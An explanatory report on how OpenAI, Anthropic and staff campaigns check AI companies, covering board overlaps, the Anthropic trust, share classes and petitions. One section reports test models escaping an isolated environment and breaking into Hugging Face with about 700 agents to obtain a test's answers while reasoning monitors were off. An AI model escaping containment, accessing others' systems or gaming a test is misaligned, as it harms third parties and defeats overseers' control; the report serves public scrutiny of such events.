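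The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, has no seat on OpenAI Group's board, but he may attend all of that board's meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The committee reviews OpenAI's safety practices in developing and releasing models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The California agreement also calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI must send the contract to the attorney general but has not made it public.

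A committee can use this power with much less disruption than the old board caused when it dismissed Altman in 2023. Holding back one model may lose sales, but it does not require employees to accept a new leader or threaten the whole company. Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 suggests that the committee can use this power in practice. He told the court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up models "many other times". He also said it had met no pushback.

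Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does something. He did not say how long the delays lasted or what they cost, and neither he nor OpenAI has publicly explained when and why the committee asked for them. Management may readily accept a short delay to finish some tests but resist one that would let a competitor take the lead. Both formal interventions were requests, and no public evidence shows the committee overruling executives who wanted to go ahead.

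### Directors with two jobs

By September 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors. Nine of them, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation's board is supposed to replace the company's directors if they fail the mission, so most of its members would be judging themselves. If it decides by simple majority, removing a company director takes six votes, and the two directors who serve only the Foundation would have to persuade four of the other nine.

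OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. A good argument for the overlap is that the 2023 board had no regular way to learn what was happening inside the company, and a wholly separate charity board might be just as badly informed. But Kolter's case shows that a director can have the information without the second job. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not reply when a news organisation asked how it would preserve the Foundation's independence.

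The overlap is harder to defend when directors also do business with OpenAI. In September, Not For Private Gain reported that six of the ten directors then serving had commercial ties to the company or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a large OpenAI customer. David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards in July 2026, when OpenAI was considering a stock market listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers.

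None of this proves that a director has put money first. Large companies often recruit directors who run other large companies, and people who use a product may understand it better. OpenAI describes everyone on the Foundation's board at the time of the restructuring, except Altman, as independent. The California agreement requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but that board decides whether a business relationship could compromise a director's judgment.

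Staffing may matter more than the number of independent seats. The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company that tests and releases models continually. The agreement requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is needed. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grant programmes. When asked about research staff, Taylor testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety", whereas the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". Given the question, his answer does not show that he had forgotten the committee. If the committee relies on the company's employees for all its analysis, it will mostly learn of risks that those employees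 have noticed and chosen to report.

### The first-year deadlines

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who served only the Foundation. It did so on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. The California agreement refers to a "current" director serving only the Foundation, and OpenAI had said that a director would "transition" to that role. Instead it brought in a newcomer, which clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the condition and let every director who sat on both boards keep both seats. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) accepted that OpenAI had met the requirement, but called it the "bare minimum" and suspected that the appointment was a public relations move after the summer's safety incidents.

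Christiano is an unlikely choice if OpenAI wanted only reassurance. In his statement on joining, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which he called rough subjective estimates. The OpenAI Foundation said its governance would be stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano has only one vote, but other directors have a reason to listen to him because his resignation, after such plain warnings, would embarrass the company.

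OpenAI Group promised to publish a report "at least annually" on its progress towards the mission, which goes further than Delaware law requires. In September Not For Private Gain noted that no report had appeared and expected the first by late October. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The agreement gives no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it is allowed to finish the year before reporting on it.

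Not For Private Gain's assessment of 20 commitments shows how little outsiders can check. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight, mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. It rated three potentially noncompliant and one partly compliant, and could not yet judge the other three, including those on the second director and the mission report. Four of the five rated compliant concern things anyone can look up: the headquarters' location, the Foundation's shares, the wording of the mission and the publication of OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its principles. The fifth concerns the committee's power to delay models, and the evidence for that came from a lawsuit.

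### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs an online platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents gained access to five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no other effect on its customers' models, data or applications.

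OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

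OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier escapes. If it did not, it had no chance to use its power to stop dangerous work. If it did, the public needs to know why it let the tests continue. The known delays all concerned models approaching release, when someone has to bring the committee a decision. The agents escaped before any release, during training and testing. The committee also has authority over development, but a part-time body may hear about a problem at that stage only if an employee decides it is serious enough to report.

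Not For Private Gain argues that the incident casts doubt on OpenAI's compliance with the mission-only rule. The evidence for a breach is incomplete. The rule binds OpenAI Group's directors, and the public record does not show that any director took part in the decision to keep testing. A careless decision can also come from overconfidence about safety rather than a desire for profit. The rule's focus on directors is a serious weakness, because employees make many of a company's most important safety decisions long before a director sees them.

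OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation. The company published a technical report in August, and outside researchers investigated too. OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. It also paused some work on its next model, Astra, until that work met stricter security requirements. It released Astra in early September. The committee has the final say on releases, but Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by then, according to a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). The committee may have examined Astra thoroughly, but outsiders have seen neither its reasons nor any conditions it imposed.

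Anthropic and Meta models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests in 2026. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious, partly because so many agents worked together and because the problem also affected training. Charitable control did not prevent OpenAI's incident, but the similar incidents at companies with different legal structures suggest that it was not the cause either.

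### Who can go to court

| Who | What they can try to enforce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | The charity's purpose and the commitments made in 2025 | They need information, staff and the political will to act |
| Stockholders of OpenAI Group | The directors' duty to balance investors' interests with the public benefit | They must hold enough shares |
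| Donors to the nonprofit | Terms attached to their gifts | Most gifts carry no enforceable terms, and time limits apply |
| The public | Nothing directly under the charity's mission | They must persuade an attorney general to act |

Bonta has the clearest route to enforcement, because either side can take a dispute over the California agreement to the San Francisco Superior Court and neither can end the agreement alone. His promise not to object to the restructuring also depended on OpenAI's having given him all the relevant facts, so in theory he could challenge the whole deal if OpenAI left any out. But investors have put enormous sums into the new company, and unwinding the deal could hurt the Foundation as well. A court or an attorney general might hesitate to go that far, so the threat may deter OpenAI less than its size suggests.

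On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. According to the state, OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The case relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to companies with no charity in control. These laws let Bonta seek court orders and money without proving what OpenAI's directors were thinking when they made a decision.

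The money may be the less important part of the case. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. If it instead counted the number of people misled, for example, the total could be far larger. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations. But any money the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would serve the public better than a heavy fine on the charity.

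The lawsuit also casts doubt on how much the state can find out under the 2025 agreement. OpenAI had promised quarterly meetings between senior staff and Bonta's office, along with timely information about its operations. Bonta now accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the company's response "extensive and transparent" and said the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet ruled.

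Stockholders are in a weaker position for now. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, the 2% holding that Delaware requires for a lawsuit was worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and the Foundation easily qualify, but Microsoft invested to make money, and the Foundation would be suing a board made up of its own directors. After a stock market listing, shares worth $2 million would be enough, so many more investors could sue, including those who think OpenAI is too cautious. The mission-only rule would help directors defend decisions about safety, though.

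Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued as a donor. He accused its leaders of breaching a charitable trust by turning the organisation to private gain. By the time of the trial he also controlled a competitor, which gave him another reason to want OpenAI restrained. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the mission. Time limits are a particular problem when an organisation drifts from its purpose in small steps, because a donor has little evidence of a breach at first and may miss the deadline by waiting for more.

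The public still learned more about the Foundation from Musk's lawsuit than from a year of voluntary disclosure. Kolter described the committee's delays and Taylor explained how he saw the Foundation's job because they were under oath. A lawsuit can make a later breach easier to detect even if it fails to enforce the promise.

### When a company drops the form

Musk's own company, xAI, shows how little a public benefit structure means if the owners can discard it. He founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form. By May 2024 the company had given up the status, after Musk had already sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Few people noticed the change until the press reported it in August 2025.

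Dropping the status does not prove that xAI became less careful, since the form had never required it to run a particular safety test or hold back a dangerous model. But anyone who had relied on the status as a promise found that the people who made it could also cancel it. OpenAI Group would find the same step harder because it needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public benefit provisions, and the Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it agrees to a change in the mission. The Foundation's veto and the state's ability to intervene are therefore the main protections for OpenAI's public purpose. The veto works only if the Foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board, are willing to use it.

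## A trust that elects the directors

Most directors of OpenAI's charity have to judge their own work before the charity can discipline the company. Anthropic instead created a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to elect most of its directors. The trust has up to five trustees, all outsiders who own no Anthropic shares. Popular AI noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) that the prospectus for the company's stock market listing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

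### How the trust works

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of the named beneficiaries most trusts have. It shares the company's goal of building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which announced the structure in 2023, the trustees must make sure the company responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests with this goal and the interests of the people it affects.

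The trust's power comes from its Class T shares, which let the trustees elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The shares pay no dividends and do not vote on ordinary matters. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of a later appointment.

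Anthropic must notify the trust before certain steps that could greatly change the business. These include handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. A Wall Street Journal report carried in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described the trust as able to block important decisions. In its own account, Anthropic promises only notice, so the trustees would have to rely on their directors to block a decision. They also depend on directors and executives to tell them if a model has failed a safety test, since notice of a sale or transfer would not reveal that.

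### The slow arrival of a majority

Anthropic's 2021 investment papers provided for an earlier version of the trust to elect its first director in 2023. The trust appointed Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, on 29 May 2024, according to the entry *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI models to check its facts. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

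It met that deadline early. On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic confirmed that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority. The trust had also chosen Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. Stockholders had elected Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

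Longterm Wiki dates the last stage in the growth of the trustees' power to November 2024. If that is right, the trustees took about 17 months to use a right they already had, and during that time directors chosen by stockholders could still outvote those chosen by the trust.

The majority then lasted less than six weeks. Kreps stepped down in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops described the board. That left three directors on each side. The company charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. For at least four months, Amodei's side would have won any vote that split the board along these lines, though there is no sign that such a vote took place. Finding a good director can take time, but the trustees left the company's most important check on its chief executive dependent on his own casting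 vote while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Independence and expertise

The trust is meant to let directors put safety ahead of profit without fear of losing their seats, because people with no money at stake choose most of the board. Anthropic reasoned that stockholders' powers to elect, remove and sue directors all push a board towards investors' financial interests. The trust takes over the powers to elect and remove directors for a majority of the seats.

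The trustees cannot own shares in Anthropic, so they are financially independent in the most obvious sense. Their other ties to the company are harder to assess, and may give them reasons to keep the founders happy. Anthropic's directors chose the first trustees, and the company is still consulted about their successors. A trustee who annoys the others can lose the post within a year. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and a trustee who runs a charity might hope for a gift. No public evidence shows that any of this has influenced a trustee.

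By October 2026, the only original trustee left was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was vacant.

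All four are accomplished, but none made his name in AI safety research. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, did, but he now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic can answer that the trustees' job is to choose directors, and that Bernanke knows more than most researchers about running a powerful institution under pressure. This is a good answer if the directors have the technical knowledge. But the four directors the trustees had chosen by April 2026 came from business, so they would probably need staff or outside experts to tell them when management was underestimating a danger.

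No trustee is known to have clashed with management in public, even when Anthropic revised its safety policy. The trustees may have found nothing serious to object to, settled disagreements privately, or been reluctant to use their power. All three would produce the same public silence, so it is very weak evidence for any of them.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. It explained that the trust was an experiment and that few people get such a design right at the first attempt. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power, because the company would have more experience by then and the stakes would be higher.

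Some override is defensible, because without one, five people who choose their own successors could control a majority of the board of a very powerful company forever, even if they became reckless or corrupt. But Anthropic gave the override to stockholders, who have the most to gain from weakening the trust when safety becomes expensive.

Longterm Wiki reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's charter set two ways to change the trust, starting one year after the trust reached full power. One required 85% of the voting power, and the other included a 75% vote of the founders' voting common stock. Stockholders with just over 15% of the votes could block a change under the 85% rule. By October 2026 the charter had changed, and Loops found that it no longer let other stockholders override the trust. Loops inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

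The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. It also quoted the trust's legal designers, who said that the agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. If trustees neglected the mission, most of those able to sue them would be people the trust is supposed to restrain. Investors have a strong reason to sue trustees who cost them money but little reason to sue over lax safety.

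Loops also raised a concern about a separate "Voting Agreement" mentioned in the charter. The agreement appears to cover the trust, but an outsider could not tell whether it limits the trustees' choice of directors. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the trust needed to know how it could be dismantled. Anthropic had good reasons to keep its structure flexible, but those reasons do not explain why it kept these documents private for three years.

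### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion through a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed in October, set out five kinds of share.

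| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, always with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
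| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |

The founders' Class F share was the largest change. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to protect them from pressure by outside stockholders. The share also elects every director whom the trust does not. Preferred stockholders used to choose one director, so outside investors lost their guaranteed representation on the board.

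The figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, show how far the founders' votes exceed their financial stake. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The seven founders own about 240 million each, or roughly 10% together. If they give away 80% of that, as they have pledged, they will own about 2%. A 2% stake would carry about 17% of the votes under Meta's ten-votes-per-share system, but Class F will still carry 50.1%.

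The founders vote the share as a group. If a majority of them cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders' votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust would still choose most of the board at that point, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to become the main power in the company. Until then, Anthropic has two centres of control, and he reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

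A listing also gives outsiders some new protections. Anthropic has to publish regular financial reports, and investors can sue if a prospectus misleads them about something important. These rules make false promises riskier, but they also encourage careful wording. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) concluded that the filing left the company "wiggle room" on its promise to put humanity first.

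Amodei told the crowd at the listing that an obsession with safety had been "built into Anthropic's DNA from the start". The founders' new votes could help him act on it, because they stop a hostile investor from taking over the company and replacing its managers. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, argued instead that the mission "needs machinery". The trust is the main mechanism meant to keep working if the founders change their minds.

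### If investors object to a delay

In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who gets to say no when money and safety conflict. Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that should earn $5 billion in six months. The four directors chosen by the trust want to spend those six months on more safety tests. The three other directors and the largest investors want to release the model now.

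1. **The board votes.** The trustees cannot stop the release themselves, so their directors must bring the question to the board. They win by four votes to three, but only if all four seats are filled and nobody changes sides. If each of the four has a 90% chance of holding firm, and each decides independently, all four do so only about 66% of the time.

2. **Management carries out the decision.** Amodei may disagree and still obey. If he refuses, the same four directors can dismiss him, but they would then face the problem that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. They would need a successor and a case that the staff believed.

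3. **The investors respond.** Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares, and public stockholders have no vote on the trust's directors. They can sell their shares or use whatever leverage they have as suppliers and customers. They can also sue. Now that Anthropic is listed, a group with $2 million in shares can accuse the directors of failing to balance the interests they must consider. Such a case would probably fail if the directors had weighed the cost carefully, because Anthropic's charter tells them to consider more than profit.

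4. **The trustees choose whether to back their directors.** Investors can lobby the trustees but cannot replace them. The trustees could keep the directors in place or remove them and appoint people who favour a release. A trustee who gives in loses no money, and neither does one who refuses.

5. **The founders and employees decide whether to intervene.** If four of the seven founders support the delay, the investors have almost no way left to force a release. If four oppose it, they still need the employees' help to overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading. Many employees own shares that the delay would make less valuable, but many also joined Anthropic because of its position on safety.

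The investors therefore cannot override the trust alone, as Anthropic intended. They can do so if they persuade one trust director, a majority of the trustees, or most of the founders along with enough employees. The founders matter most because they run the company, know its models better than any trustee and elect the other three directors. If the founders want to release a dangerous model, the delay depends on four part-time directors and on employees who refuse to help remove those directors.

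### Compared with OpenAI's nonprofit

Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company than most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors. None of the four trustees in office in October sat on Anthropic's board, whereas most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. The trust also has no financial stake that would lose value if a safety decision hurt the business.

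OpenAI's structure gives its overseers stronger powers than Anthropic's does. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release without winning a vote on the company's board. Anthropic's directors must weigh investors' interests even in safety decisions, which OpenAI's directors are barred from doing. Anthropic also has no equivalent of OpenAI's enforceable agreement with California, although attorneys general can still use consumer protection and other general laws against it.

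Both companies have kept important governance documents private. More is known about how OpenAI's overseers have used their power, mainly because a lawsuit forced them to testify. No trustee or trust-appointed director at Anthropic is known to have given similar testimony.

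## Staff petitions, pledges and pressure from within

If Anthropic's founders and trustees disagreed about delaying a model, the outcome could depend on which side the employees took. Employees don't choose directors at Anthropic or OpenAI, but neither company can build or release a model without them. Sofia Liguori, a former researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that AI regulation cannot succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else does.

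### The argument for relying on employees

The case for treating employees as the strongest check on an AI company has four premises:

1. They are hard to replace.
2. They know when the company breaks a promise.
3. They care more about the mission than about their shares.
4. They can act together.

If all four are true, a chief executive who breaks a safety promise can expect a strike or a mass departure that the company could not withstand. But employees strengthen a promise only when they want the company to keep it. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a threat to leave can be, but they used it against the board that was supposed to protect the mission.

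Staff at the leading companies have since organised several campaigns. A campaign is good evidence for the argument if the staff opposed their managers and risked something by doing so.

| Campaign | Did staff oppose management? | What did they risk? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | Yes | Thousands signed a petition and several resigned | Google gave up the work and promised not to build AI for weapons |
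| "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | Yes, if their managers meant to accept the Pentagon's terms | Their standing at work, though about half of the early signatories withheld their names | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon |
| Letter against classified work, Google, April 2026 | Yes | Their standing at work, including that of more than 20 senior managers | Google signed the contract the same day |
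| Objections to a super PAC, OpenAI, 2026 | Yes | Their standing at work, and in a few cases their own money | OpenAI's president dropped a second donation |
| "Pacing the Frontier", several companies, July 2026 | No | Very little at Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

### Military work at Google and OpenAI

Project Maven was a US military programme that used AI to analyse aerial surveillance images. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI Principles, in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

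This is the clearest success for staff at any of these companies, but its effects were limited. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. The protest therefore did not stop the images from being analysed. Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025. The staff had won a commitment without any means of enforcing it, and Google dropped it once the company wanted military business and its employees had less bargaining power.

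The next large protest began in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of both companies to refuse the same two uses. Its organisers said they had no ties to any AI company. The signatories accused the government of playing the companies off against each other, and thought this could work only while staff at each company were unsure what the others would do. The letter was partly a way for employees to find out how many others agreed with them.

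The letter had just over 200 signatures on the first Thursday, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Two days later it had 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Nolan put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put it at almost 1,000. Google's parent company employed nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so the late February signatories were about 0.3% of the parent company's workforce and roughly 1% of OpenAI's. The share among people who build AI models was probably higher, since most of Google's staff do other work.

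That Friday, Altman told employees that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. OpenAI said it could enforce the red lines itself because it had kept full control of its technical safeguards. Critics thought it had accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected. At least one senior employee, the head of hardware and robotics, resigned over the deal.

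In April more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down all classified military work. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed a classified contract the same day. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google will help it adjust the models' safety filters on request.

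Google can point to contract language that addresses its employees' main concerns, but that language may be unenforceable. The contract states that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and a spokesperson said Google remained committed to both limits. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that the wording about intended use has no legal force, so the Pentagon would not breach the contract by ignoring it.

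Some DeepMind staff in London concluded that they needed legal rights. In May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there backed a bid for recognition (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google pointed out that its wider workforce had not voted. The organisers want the company to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. On 12 November, their two unions asked a British government body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a WIRED report, adds that the law would require Google to respect the result. DeepMind said it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith.

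About 1,200 people could gain a recognised union and still not get what they want, because the union might have no right to bargain over weapons. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's legal position is that a union could negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts the company accepts.

### A petition that management supported

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't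 want a pause", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wanted governments to be able to arrange a pause if it became necessary.

The statement had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted an early estimate of the share of each company's staff that had signed.

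| Company | Signatures counted | Estimated staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Andrew Trask, who made the estimate, counted signatures by searching the petition's web page for each company's name and took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. The Google figure is the least reliable because its staff number appears to cover only DeepMind, while the signatories included people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. As a share of all staff at Google's parent company, the figure would be about 0.1%.

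Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition within about a day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A junior Anthropic researcher who signed was agreeing with her chief executive, so her signature is no evidence that she would oppose him.

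The petition is better evidence of what people at these companies believe. More than 1,300 of them, many with shares that could lose value in a slowdown, said publicly or to the organisers that the world may need a way to slow AI development. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording played down the danger. Mowshowitz agreed in part, but thought a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatories.

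Fear of retaliation may persist even when a petition is this mild. akrolsmir's first-day copy of the list, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 of 1,134 signatories (24%) withheld their names. Some may have signed before they knew what their employers thought, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

The companies also had a commercial reason to agree. A firm that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, whereas a rule that slows everyone protects its position. Endorsing the petition did not oblige any company to do anything, so it gave employees no promise to hold their own company to. Development continued, and in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a big step towards AGI. Around the same time, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer"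 (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). His statement was consistent with the petition, whose premise was that no company could safely slow down alone.

### The donation that OpenAI's president dropped

OpenAI's staff had more success on an issue where the company had less to lose. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The group had campaigned for a federal law to override state AI laws, and it spent millions opposing Alex Bores, the sponsor of a New York AI safety bill.

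In May 2026 employees raised the issue of the super PAC Leading the Future with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, at a tense meeting described in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI published a statement saying that it did not direct the super PAC and that no outside political group spoke for it. Several employees publicly welcomed the statement. Transformer then reported that Lehane had advised on the super PAC's creation, and that the head of an allied group had named OpenAI as one of that group's funders. OpenAI replied that it had never funded the group and that Lehane was no longer involved.

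Seven OpenAI employees also gave more than $215,000 of their own money to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour stricter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). This was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given, so it could not match their influence on elections. But the donations were a stronger sign of commitment than signing a petition, because they averaged about $31,000 per person and put the donors openly at odds with one of the most powerful people in their company.

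OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been expected to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told staff in the autumn he had no plans to do so. Semafor's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and credits the staff with the result.

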